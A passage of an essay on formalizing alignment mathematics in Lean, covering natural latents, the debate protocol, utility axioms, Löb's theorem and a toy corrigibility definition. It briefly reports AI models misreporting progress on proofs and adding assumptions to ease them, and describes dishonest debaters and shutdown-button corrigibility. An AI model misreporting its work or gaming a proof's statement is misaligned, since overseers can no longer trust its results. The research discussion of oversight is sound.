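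We can fix Λ′ by deleting the extra coin. It is harder to know what to delete if X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die and Λ is the bias. The bias mediates, because the rolls are independent once we know it. Either batch gives a decent estimate of the bias, which the other improves only slightly. But 500 rolls don't determine the later decimal places, so we could round the bias. If we round too much, one batch still helps to predict the other, and if we round too little, some of the remaining digits are still guesswork. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a good compromise always exists, so that whenever two variables have a stochastic natural latent with error ε, they also have a deterministic one with an error not much larger than ε.

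### Why they wanted the theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that somebody could translate Bob's concept into hers. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system.

The proof assumes that both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's is also redundant, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is information that the two variables share. Bob's latent must contain all such information, since otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still be related after we learned it, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, if every mediating latent Bob might use determines Alice's, then X₁ does, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. By the same argument X₂ determines it too, so Alice's latent is redundant. The natural latents are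 therefore exactly the ones that Alice is guaranteed to be able to translate.

Redundancy here means deterministic redundancy. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that deterministic natural latents are also unique, up to relabelling and a small error. Stochastic ones can carry any amount of irrelevant noise, like the extra coin, but they are easier to look for in a dataset, because a researcher can search for three variables such that each mediates between the other two. If the conjecture is true, a researcher who finds a stochastic natural latent in data can conclude that a deterministic one exists too.

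On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They said an error of 2ε or 3ε would be fine, but they would have to think about anything much larger.

### The published proof

Four months later they closed the bounty with their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). They had spent most of that time on the problem and expected to base nearly all their later work on natural latents on the result. They also planned to largely abandon stochastic natural latents.

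The proof starts by replacing Λ with a resampled version. In an example suggested by a reader, the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. You resample the temperature by looking only at the mirror and drawing a new temperature from the distribution conditional on the mirror's state. Once you know that state, your skin gives no further information about the new temperature, so one redundancy condition now holds exactly. The rest of the proof merges values of the new latent until it is deterministic. All of this depends on the other redundancy condition still holding approximately after the resampling, with an error that grows by at most a fixed factor.

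Wentworth and Lorell had proved this separately, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), with a factor of 9. They measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which says how badly the distribution Q predicts outcomes that really follow P. The divergence is awkward to work with because it doesn't behave like a distance. In particular, P can be close to Q and Q close to R while P is far from R. The proof gets round this in three steps:

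1. Replace Λ by a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by the same small number, so if the bound fails anywhere, it also fails for arbitrarily small errors. It is enough to prove the bound for those.
2. When the errors are very small, P and Q are very close, so replace the divergence by the first terms of its Taylor expansion, which give 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))². The sum is a version of the squared Hellinger distance, which obeys ordinary geometry.
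3. Get from one end to the other in three hops, each of length at most √ε in suitable units. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

One reader found everything clear except the first step, which felt like magic and so a little suspicious. The first step is correct, but the second step fails for the distributions the first one produces.

### The term that does not vanish

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to attempt the bounty, mainly to get experience with this kind of proof. The published proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to understand each step of it and try to improve the factor. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they recall that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and then spent several days making sure of it. They reported it in October 2025, about seven weeks after the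 bounty closed.

With δ = √Q(x) − √P(x), each outcome x contributes 2δ² to the estimate in the second step. The proof drops the next term in the expansion, −(2/3)δ³/√P(x), whose size relative to the 2δ² term is proportional to δ/√P(x). For a fixed P, this ratio goes to zero as Q approaches P, so the dropped term can be ignored. But the scaling in the first step shrinks P(x) and Q(x) together, so δ and √P(x) shrink at the same rate and the dropped term stays the same size relative to the one the proof keeps.

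For example, suppose one outcome has probability z under P and z/10,000 under Q, and a second outcome has the remaining probability in each case.

| z | Actual divergence | Estimate from step 2 | Actual ÷ estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.00821 | 0.00196 | 4.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000821 | 0.00000196 | 4.2 |

Making z a thousand times smaller makes both numbers a thousand times smaller, so the estimate is still wrong by a factor of 4.2. If we replace 10,000 with larger and larger numbers, the factor grows without limit.

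In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, its authors first replied that the flaw might not be fatal. They argued that the whole expansion is multiplied by P(x), so the dropped term goes to zero. It does, but the term they had kept goes to zero just as fast. After more work they agreed that the estimate is valid only when Q(x)/P(x) is close to 1, and multiplying by P(x) doesn't ensure that. They soon estimated a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw in a big part of their theory.

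Gillen and Harwood had also found a counterexample to the resampling theorem itself, in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to show that the factor has no upper limit, so no fix to the second step could have made the theorem true.

### What Lean would have rejected

The mistake is about the order of two quantifiers, like the ambiguous sentence about bounded functions that the Banach lattice group has to watch for. In shorthand rather than complete Lean, with `H` for the sum of squared differences in step 2 and `P` and `Q` for distributions without zeros on a finite set, there are two things "the estimate is accurate when P and Q are close" could mean:

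```
∀ P, ∃ r > 0, ∀ Q, dist P Q < r → |KL P Q - 2 * H P Q| ≤ 0.01 * H P Q
∃ r > 0, ∀ P Q, dist P Q < r → |KL P Q - 2 * H P Q| ≤ 0.01 * H P Q
```

The top line is true, but it allows a different threshold r for each P. The table shows that the bottom line, which requires one threshold that works for every P, is false. Wentworth and Lorell's justification, that the divergence is smooth and P and Q get arbitrarily close, establishes only the top line. Their proof needs the bottom line because P changes every time they scale the errors down.

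Someone formalizing the proof would have had to choose between the two lines. Nobody could have proved the bottom line as a lemma. The top line could have been proved, but applying it to the scaled distributions would have required a proof that Q was within r of P, where r depends on the scaled P and shrinks along with it. Either way, Lean would have shown an open goal at the step where the argument fails.

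Nobody formalized the flawed proof, so this is a reconstruction. But there is some evidence that formalization tends to expose errors at the step where they occur. In *KAPPA*, Wang (2026) used AI agents to translate three published statistics papers into Lean, giving them the versions from before public corrections and not telling them what the corrections were. In all three, the agents found the error at the step identified in the correction. They were told to follow each paper's own proof instead of inventing another, which is presumably part of why they found the errors.

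It took a counterexample to show that the theorem was false. Lean would not have revealed this to Wentworth and Lorell, because an open goal may only mean that the user hasn't found the right lemma. Also, "this expansion is valid for small errors" is the sort of routine claim that a busy person closes with `sorry` and plans to come back to.

Both teams had found such counterexamples but did not believe them at first. Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar ones in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding error, since nearly all the probability was on one outcome. On the other team, one researcher had checked the proof carefully and was so confident of every step that they spent a full day looking for a bug in their code. The original post also included a graph that seemed to confirm the theorem, with an apparent worst case of about 8, just under the theorem's bound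 of 9.

Gillen and Harwood switched to a package for exact arithmetic because the usual one was making rounding errors, then found that the new package sometimes lost precision without warning, and moved to a third. As in the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe, the software's feedback was quick but ambiguous, so people with a convincing argument could explain it away. An error from Lean at the second step would have been harder to dismiss.

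I would not conclude that the two of them should have spent those 20 hours in Lean.

### Looking for a repair by hand

The flaw invalidated the proof, but the conjecture could still be true, since another route from stochastic to deterministic latents might avoid resampling. On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a correct resampling theorem that measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so the argument by hops works without a Taylor expansion. But the rest of the theory used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Lorell was unsure whether it made sense to switch all of it.

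Gillen and Harwood kept the original measure and looked for deterministic latents simple enough to analyse. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the mediation error I(X₁;X₂). A latent that copies X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂), the uncertainty left in X₁ once X₂ is known. If the latent copies X₂ instead, the error is H(X₂|X₁). So every pair of variables has a deterministic latent whose error is the smallest of these three numbers. Showing that no stochastic latent has a much smaller error would have proved the conjecture.

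A reader pointed out an obstacle. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, with error 0. The constant latent has an error of k bits, and so do the copies of X₁ and X₂. Since k can be any size, the smallest of these three errors can be arbitrarily large even when the best possible error is 0, so the plan can't work for variables in general. Nobody used a proof assistant in this exchange. The reader needed only to think of an example, as Luke at Imperial would have needed to think of 6 and 12.

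Their computer searches were more encouraging. For variables with two values each, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For variables with three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79. They called this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture but said they had no good leads on a proof. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one in the next year or two, which happened seven months later.

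### The theorem in Lean

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of getting AI models to formalize and prove the conjecture in Lean. The resulting theorem compares sums of errors. There is a number C such that, for any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, some deterministic function Γ of the pair satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)]

for every latent Λ. The order of the quantifiers matters here too. C comes first, so the same number has to work for every distribution, however many values the variables have. If C could depend on the distribution, the theorem would say very little.

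This also gives a bound in the form the bounty required. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each deterministic error is at most 3Cε.

In the first version, C was 1771, while Lorell hoped for something between 2 and 5. A constant that large makes the theorem almost useless for small systems. Two variables with two values each share at most 1 bit of information, so the constant latent never has a total error above 1 bit. The theorem gives a better bound than that only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/1771 of a bit, or about 0.0006 bits.

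One reader quickly got the number down to 698 using Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and further work soon brought it to 96 and then below 7. With C = 7, the theorem is informative for the same small variables whenever the stochastic errors total less than about 0.14 bits.

Lorell's experiments had suggested that the true constant, C, was about 1.84, close to the 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood had found. A reader suspected it was higher and produced a Lean proof that C must be at least 1.948. The lower bound has since passed 2, so some distributions are worse than any found in many hours of computer searches. The searches had correctly indicated that the conjecture was true but underestimated the constant, and nobody could have told from the graphs which result to trust.

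### A proof nobody has read

Lorell declined to write the proof in ordinary prose, saying it was not presentable. When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, Lorell did not know, but said the answer might already be in the Lean proof, whose internals Lorell had not gone over very carefully. Lorell described this as both a drawback and a selling point of formalizing.

Without a completed formal check, even a patient expert may be unable to use a model's proof. Another reader had spent about two weeks encouraging Claude Fable to prove the same conjecture in the background, and the model reported a similar result with a large constant. The reader didn't trust it and asked for a formalization. For another week the model kept reporting that it was nearly done. By then it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the reader gave up because they could not tell how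 much of the argument was sound. Lorell's proof might be just as ugly, but because Lean had checked it, other people could start building on it the same day.

The drawback is that the proof has not yet taught anyone much about natural latents, though several readers hoped it would. One promised to spend however long it took to understand a proof with a small constant. Another argued that the constant is a rough guide to whether a proof is worth reading. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 must rely on wasteful steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds, while a nearly tight proof must follow the structure of the problem more closely. That seems plausible to me, though a tight proof can also be unreadable.

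Gillen and Harwood, by contrast, spent 20 hours on a proof that turned out to be wrong. They learned when the Taylor expansion of a divergence is safe, how resampling can fail, and how much error the simplest deterministic latents introduce. They also found a flaw in somebody else's informal argument, a skill that Larry at Imperial doubted Lean had taught him. The incorrect proof has so far been more useful for a newcomer's education than the correct one.

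### Did Lean check the right theorem?

One reader worried that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended, which in that reader's experience happens even with simple proofs. Somebody else had asked two AI models to look for exploits and compare the statement with the conjecture, and both had approved it. But another commenter observed that models can make the same mistake without conspiring, because reading a text written in a certain frame of mind may put the checker in that frame of mind too.

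Another reader had formalized the conjecture independently and without AI before Lorell's post appeared, which provided a much better test. With a little connecting code, Lorell's files proved that version too. The reader also ran the result through comparator, and after that no longer had to trust any AI output.

Equivalence alone would be weak evidence, because any two proven theorems are logically equivalent, even 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. This test is stronger because a person wrote the second statement before any proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The same reader had seen AI systems add assumptions to make their job easier. If Lorell's version had contained such an assumption, the connecting code would have had to prove it from scratch.

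Both people worked from the same definitions and could still have misread the blog post in the same way, but those definitions are short. A mentor could easily copy the method by having two students formalize a conjecture separately and then derive each other's version. Wherever the students got stuck, they would probably have found an ambiguity in the conjecture or a mistake in one of the formalizations.

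Lowering the constant caused a smaller mismatch. After the bound fell to 698, an AI model reran the check for a reader and confirmed that the code compiled, contained no `sorry` and used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that 698 appeared in a new theorem about an intermediate quantity, while the main theorem that other people would import still had 1771. Both theorems were correct, but anyone who cited the main theorem for the new bound would have been wrong, at least until somebody updated the file.

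### A stronger version that is false

One reader wanted a theorem that treats the errors separately instead of bounding their sum. It would say that some deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, and would bound that latent's redundancy error alone. Another reader's copy of Claude Opus 5 showed that this version is false, using a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

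Let X₁ be a fair coin, and let X₂ be a copy of it that comes out wrong with probability q = 0.1. If we know one of them, our uncertainty about the other is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits,

so they share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. For the stochastic latent, use a display that shows X₁ with probability λ = 0.1 and is otherwise blank. When it is blank, which happens 90% of the time, X₁ and X₂ are as closely related as ever, so the mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 bits. The display tells someone who knows X₂ something new only in the other 10% of cases, so the redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits.

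The deterministic latent must have a mediation error of at most 0.478. The constant latent's error is 0.531, which is slightly too high. Any other deterministic latent has to distinguish between some of the four possible pairs. If the pairs are arranged in a circle, 00, 01, 11, 10, neighbours differ in one coin. Dividing the circle into separate groups takes at least two cuts. Each cut separates two pairs that have one coin in common, so someone who sees only that coin can't tell which side of the cut the pair is on. This leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty in the half of cases where the coin has that value. Two cuts therefore leave an average of at least 0.469 bits in total, and copying X₁ leaves exactly that much.

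| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display that is usually blank | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The lowest redundancy error among the admissible deterministic latents is ten times that of the stochastic one. The ratio is 1/λ, so it would be 100 with λ = 0.01, and no constant bounds it for every λ. Lorell's theorem still holds, because the copy of X₁ has a smaller sum than the display.

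The display gets its advantage by behaving like a copy 10% of the time and like a constant the rest of the time. This mixing brings its mediation error slightly below the constant's while adding very little redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't mix, so it has to take on the redundancy error of a whole copy to get under the same limit. Relaxing the limit by even 0.1 bits makes the constant admissible again, and the constant has no redundancy error. The reader who had wanted the stronger version agreed that it was false and began looking at a weaker one.

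A learner who had tried to prove the stronger version in Lean could have spent weeks on it without Lean ever reporting that the goal was impossible. Working through the two-coin example takes an afternoon at most and also shows what the sum in Lorell's theorem is for.

### Weak and strong natural latents

A contributor then extended the theorem from two observed variables to any number, thanks mainly to GPT-5.6. The contributor wrote that they had looked over the formal statements and definitions and were happy with them, but admitted in the same message that they had just noticed the theorem was about the wrong kind of latent.

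With more than two variables, the information in Λ can be redundant in different senses. For a strong natural latent, any single variable is enough to recover Λ. For a weak one, we may need all the variables except one, whichever one is left out. With two variables, "all except one" leaves exactly one, so the definitions agree, and Lorell's original theorem could not have shown which one a generalization would use. The contributor had intended to use the strong definition but proved a bound for the weak one.

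An example with three variables shows the difference between weak and strong natural latents. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the results of two fair coin tosses, and X₃ records whether they match. Let Λ be the pair (X₁, X₂). Any two of the three variables determine Λ, and Λ determines all three, so Λ is an exact weak natural latent. But X₁ alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ, so Λ is not a strong one. These variables have no exact strong natural latent, because each variable would have to determine it alone. Any two of the variables are independent, so only a constant meets that condition, and a constant doesn't explain why any two of the variables determine the third.

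Lean accepted the theorem because it was true. The contributor soon added proofs for strong natural latents and for everything in between, so the slip did little harm. It is still a useful warning, because the person who made it knew the subject, had read the definitions with the right question in mind, and had approved them. Testing the formal definition on the three coins would have revealed the difference before a human or AI started on the proof.

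## Debate, expected utility and Löb's theorem: other alignment results in proof assistants

People have formalized only a few other alignment results in proof assistants, including a protocol for debates between AI systems, a theorem about rational choice, and work on programs that reason about their own proofs. A beginner can learn from each of them. The theorem about rational choice is useful mainly because one of its Lean versions has a serious mistake in its axioms.

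### A debate the judge can settle by checking one step

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks that are too long to check. One system defends an answer, another looks for mistakes, and a human judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that under certain conditions the judge has to check only one step, however long the task is. They also formalized their main theorem in Lean, mostly to learn the language's current version.

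One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan for the review tells the AI system to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree about what counts as one, so the theorem treats human judgement as a source of random yes-or-no answers. The Lean code calls the debaters Alice and Bob and the judge Vera. Each judgement in the plan works like this:

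1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 3/4 that a study has a flaw.
2. Bob accepts the number or objects.
3. If Bob accepts, a random draw with that probability decides the answer and the debate continues.
4. If Bob objects, Vera asks people about this one question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

Alice could still cheat by getting every probability slightly wrong. Suppose a plan involves 100 human judgements and fails if anyone objects, but nobody would. If Alice gives each objection a probability of 1%, the plan's calculated probability of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, when it should be zero. The theorem therefore assumes that the plan is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. K has to be 100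 for this plan, but is only about 2 for a majority vote of 100 judgements that each come out yes 90% of the time.

For a K-Lipschitz plan with T steps, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to K²T, and the number of human answers Vera needs grows with K² but not with T. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol still gives about 20 million answers to settle one objection, so the theorem describes how the work grows but doesn't provide a procedure anyone could run today. The Lean version has different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust if in doubt.

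Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, posted the code for the protocol. In simplified form, one step is:

```
def step (alice : Alice) (bob : Bob) (vera : Vera) (y : Vector Bool n) := do
  let p ← alice y
  if ← bob y p then
    let x ← bernoulli p
    return .ok (y.cons x)
  else
    return .error (← vera y p)
```

The line with `bernoulli` makes the random draw, which Alice and Bob produce together in the paper. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two and keep the fractional part. The result is random as long as one of them picked at random. In Lean the draw is a fixed part of the protocol, so nobody can tamper with it. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* lists other differences. The Lean version counts only requests for human judgement as time and leaves out memory use. It also requires the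 Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, while the paper requires it for all inputs, so the Lean theorem is slightly stronger in this respect.

A beginner could easily get the paper's Lipschitz condition wrong when formalizing it. The condition uses "less than" to compare the source of human answers with any *other* source. If the beginner wrote "every source" instead, the condition would also compare the source of human answers with itself. Both sides would then be 0, and since 0 < 0 is false, no plan would satisfy the condition.

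Even experts have to ask about conventions. When Irving announced a theorem with "soundness 3/5", Buzzard asked whether this was a mark out of 5, and Irving explained that it was a probability of success. The paper gives the same guarantee as soundness 2/5, where soundness means the highest probability that the judge wrongly says yes.

The theorem does not cover arguments too long for people to check even in principle. A dishonest debater might quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. The three researchers returned to this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

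### Expected utility and an axiom that is too strong

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. Alignment theorists often rely on this when they model an AI system as having a utility function. The preferences are between lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. Write p ≽ q if lottery p is at least as good as q, and p ≻ q if it is strictly better. The usual axioms are:

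- Order: any two lotteries are comparable, and if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

The utilities come from the continuity axiom. Suppose someone's favourite holiday is Paris, with utility 1, and their least favourite is a remote village, with utility 0. If they like Rome exactly as much as a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, Rome has utility 0.7. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and scale.

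Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, formalized the theorem in Isabelle in 2018. A Lean version followed in 2025. It splits independence into one rule for strict preference and another for indifference, which together are equivalent to the usual axiom. It also changes continuity. If p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, there must be numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

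This fails when q equals p. Suppose you prefer an apple to an orange, and let p and q both be the apple and r the orange. The axiom then requires some gamble between the apple and the orange to be better than getting the apple for sure. By independence, every such gamble is worse. The same argument applies to any strict preference, so only someone who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the axioms. The theorem that a utility function exists is still true, but you can prove it by giving every outcome utility 0.

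So the Lean formalization did not correct the textbook here, and it introduced a mistake that the Isabelle version doesn't have. Parsert allows mixing proportions of 0 and 1, so when q equals p the required mixture is p. The Lean version excludes 0 and 1 to avoid trivial mixtures, but this case needs one. Requiring p ≻ q and q ≻ r would also have fixed the mistake.

The summary of the Isabelle proof, *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), describes the axioms as both necessary and sufficient. They are necessary if everyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies them. Trying to prove this would have exposed the mistake, because with utility 1 for the apple and 0 for the orange, the goal becomes α > 1, while the assumptions include α < 1. The 2025 code has such a proof for independence, but its published examples don't include one for continuity.

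### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

Suppose an AI system accepts an action only if it can prove the action safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that works the same way. A natural argument for the successor's safety is that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if a consistent system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can already prove P. So the AI system can't prove in general that whatever is provable by its own methods is true, only that this holds for claims it can already prove.

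The notation □P means "P is provable". The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if □L, then P". Logicians know how to construct such sentences.

1. Assume □L. Since L implies "if □L, then P", that implication is provable too.
2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable. Together with step 1, this gives □P.
3. So □L implies □P. By the theorem's assumption, □P implies P, so □L implies P.
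4. But "if □L, then P" is what L says, so we have proved L, and therefore □L.
5. By step 3, P follows.

If P is "0 = 1", the assumption is that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that the system is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar gave the proof assistant HOL4 a way to infer P from "P is provable". They had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, which made the system used for the inference stronger than the one in which P was proved, and Löb's theorem allows this. A year later, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein formalized versions of Löb's theorem in another proof assistant, Agda. Beginners who prefer Lean can start with Formalized Formal Logic's *Lean4 Logic Formalization*, which covers Gödel's theorem and GL, the logic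 of provability. This is useful practice because students easily slip from "provable" to "true" in prose, whereas in Lean P and □P ("P is provable") are different formulas and each step between them needs a justification.

### Results that are only partly formalized

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of some of its results, including one about a learner that needs at most N − 1 questions to a teacher. The paper lists what is still unproved in Lean, and much of it concerns whether the project's definitions match the standard ones, such as the usual definition of a machine that can consult an outside source. Until someone proves in Lean that they match, Lean doesn't verify that the theorems are about the standard objects.

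Logical induction would be a much larger project to formalize, and may not have a machine-checked version yet. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wanted to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has settled, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory can't do this because, if the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2.

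Their solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. Roughly, the prices are good if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. The paper is more than 120 pages long, and "efficiently" would probably be one of the hardest words to formalize. The debate project avoided a similar difficulty by counting only the requests for human judgement. A student could still learn a lot by formalizing just the definition of a trader.

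Some theorists lack the basic formal definitions their work needs. In *lunatic at large s shortform*, lunatic at large found game theory almost completely absent from Mathlib, and so had no framework for checking an AI system's proofs about any of their research questions. Writing the missing game theory definitions would be useful work for a beginner, provided someone reviews them.

### A policy that is corrigible because nobody presses the button

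The following example is an illustration and does not come from a published formalization. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A student might define a policy as corrigible if it stops whenever someone presses the shutdown button:

```
inductive Hour | morning | evening
inductive Act | work | stop

def Pressed (_ : Hour) : Prop := False

def Corrigible (policy : Hour → Act) : Prop :=
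  ∀ t, Pressed t → policy t = Act.stop

theorem all_corrigible (policy : Hour → Act) :
    Corrigible policy := by
  intro t h
  exact False.elim h
```

The model has two times of day and two actions. The definition of `Corrigible` looks sensible, but `Pressed` is false at both times, perhaps because the student meant to fill it in later. Since nobody ever presses the button, it is vacuously true that every policy stops when someone does, even a policy that never stops. Lean accepts the theorem, and a student who gave it a more impressive name might report that a particular AI design is provably corrigible.

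The 2025 Lean code on expected utility contains a real example of a similar weakness, in its definition of aligned preferences for an AI system. One condition is supposed to make the system avoid catastrophes. It requires that for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the system considers at least as good. But q can be p itself, so the condition rules out nothing. Another condition is supposed to make the system defer to people. If the human and AI preference relations read in the same direction, this condition is backwards, because when people prefer a cure to a poison, it requires the system to rank the poison at least as high as the cure.

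*Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that helps people find unfaithful AI-written code by narrowing down which definitions and statements they have to read. The tool could direct a reader to `Pressed`, but the reader would still have to notice the problem.

### Three exercises for a new definition

A mentor could ask the student to prove three things before using a definition in a theorem:

- An example: some policy that should count as corrigible does.
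- A non-example: some policy that should not count doesn't.
- The hypotheses can hold: someone does press the button at some point.

In the model above, the student could do the first exercise but not the other two, because both statements are false. Suppose the student now changes `Pressed` so that someone presses the button in the evening. With this definition in place of the old one, and the theorem `all_corrigible` removed, all three proofs go through:

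```
def Pressed (t : Hour) : Prop := t = Hour.evening

def obedient : Hour → Act
  | .morning => .work
  | .evening => .stop

def defiant (_ : Hour) : Act := .work

example : Corrigible obedient := by
  intro t h
  cases h
  rfl

example : ¬ Corrigible defiant := by
  intro h
  have bad : Act.work = Act.stop := h .evening rfl
  cases bad

example : ∃ t, Pressed t := ⟨.evening, rfl⟩
```

Different mistakes fail different exercises, as the other definitions in this section show:

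| Exercise | Button never pressed | Lipschitz condition for "every source" | 2025 continuity axiom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Works | Fails: no plan qualifies | Fails for anyone who prefers apples to oranges |
| Non-example | Fails: every policy qualifies | Works | Works: circular preferences don't qualify |
| Hypotheses can hold | Fails | Fails | Works, but only with total indifference |

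Someone who checked only that the 2025 axioms were consistent would have missed the mistake, because an agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies them. To catch this kind of mistake, the example used to test the axioms has to be a case people care about.

The choice of non-example matters just as much. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines corrigibility in three parts: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't stop people from pressing it, and doesn't try to press it itself. The student's definition contains only the first part. Suppose the model also let a policy lock the button away in the morning so that nobody could press it in the evening. The student's definition would count that policy as corrigible, and a student who tried to prove otherwise would get stuck and might realise that the definition needs the second part. But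 somebody has to think of that policy first, because no proof assistant will suggest it.

### Is it the right concept?

A definition can pass all these tests and still be the wrong one to study. In *Agent foundations*, Altair points out that mathematicians can start from any axioms and prove valid theorems, whether or not the axioms describe anything real. Altair still expects that good concepts of a corrigible agent and a safe optimizer exist, and compares them to the concept of computation. Once people had a definition that captured computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking the definition against reality again.

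The critic who replied at length suspects that computation is a special case, since people have failed to formalize many other intuitive ideas. The critic also asks what coherence arguments (arguments that a rational agent must act like a utility maximizer) prove about agents. A Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't settle this, even with the continuity axiom repaired, because it doesn't show that any AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms.

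One reply is that formalizing at least exposes choices that prose leaves unstated, such as who makes the random draw in a debate. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) give another example, from decision theory, in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*. One of their conditions required the utility difference between two fixed outcomes to equal any number someone might name. Working with a simple model in Lean showed them that this was too strong, since a difference of 1 can't also be 2. They corrected the condition by letting the outcomes vary.

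The reply is right, but exposing a choice doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. In the abstract of the same paper, Li and colleagues describe a model in which people's utilities for two things add up, and say that it violates a condition called double cancellation. The condition is usually that if (a, y) is as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is as good as (c, y), then (a, z) is as good as (c, x). If utilities add up, the first two facts are equations, and adding them gives the third, so the model can't violate the usual condition. The theorem they cite is about whether certain sequences of values are dense, which is a different property. Unless they use "double cancellation" in an unusual sense, their claim in the abstract goes beyond what they proved.

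Formal proofs can provide some evidence that a concept is worth studying. People trust the definition of computation partly because Alan Turing and Alonzo Church defined it in very different ways that turned out to be equivalent. Theorists could compare independent definitions of corrigibility in Lean, much as a reader compared two formalizations of the natural latents conjecture.

None of this helps with a concept that has no formal statement yet. Theorists usually model debate as a dispute about the output of a fixed computation. But lunatic at large realised that this doesn't fit a question such as whether a submarine will be watertight at a depth of 1 km. A fully detailed simulation might take ten thousand years, so an engineer has to choose a level of detail that gives a trustworthy answer in a practical amount of time. The suggested solution is to ask each debater how fine the simulation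 must be for their answer to stop changing. If one says 1 cm and the other says 1 mm, the judge runs it at 1 mm.

The idea came from thinking about a case where the existing definition was no use. A mentor could have students collect such cases before they write any Lean, and use them later to test the definitions they propose.
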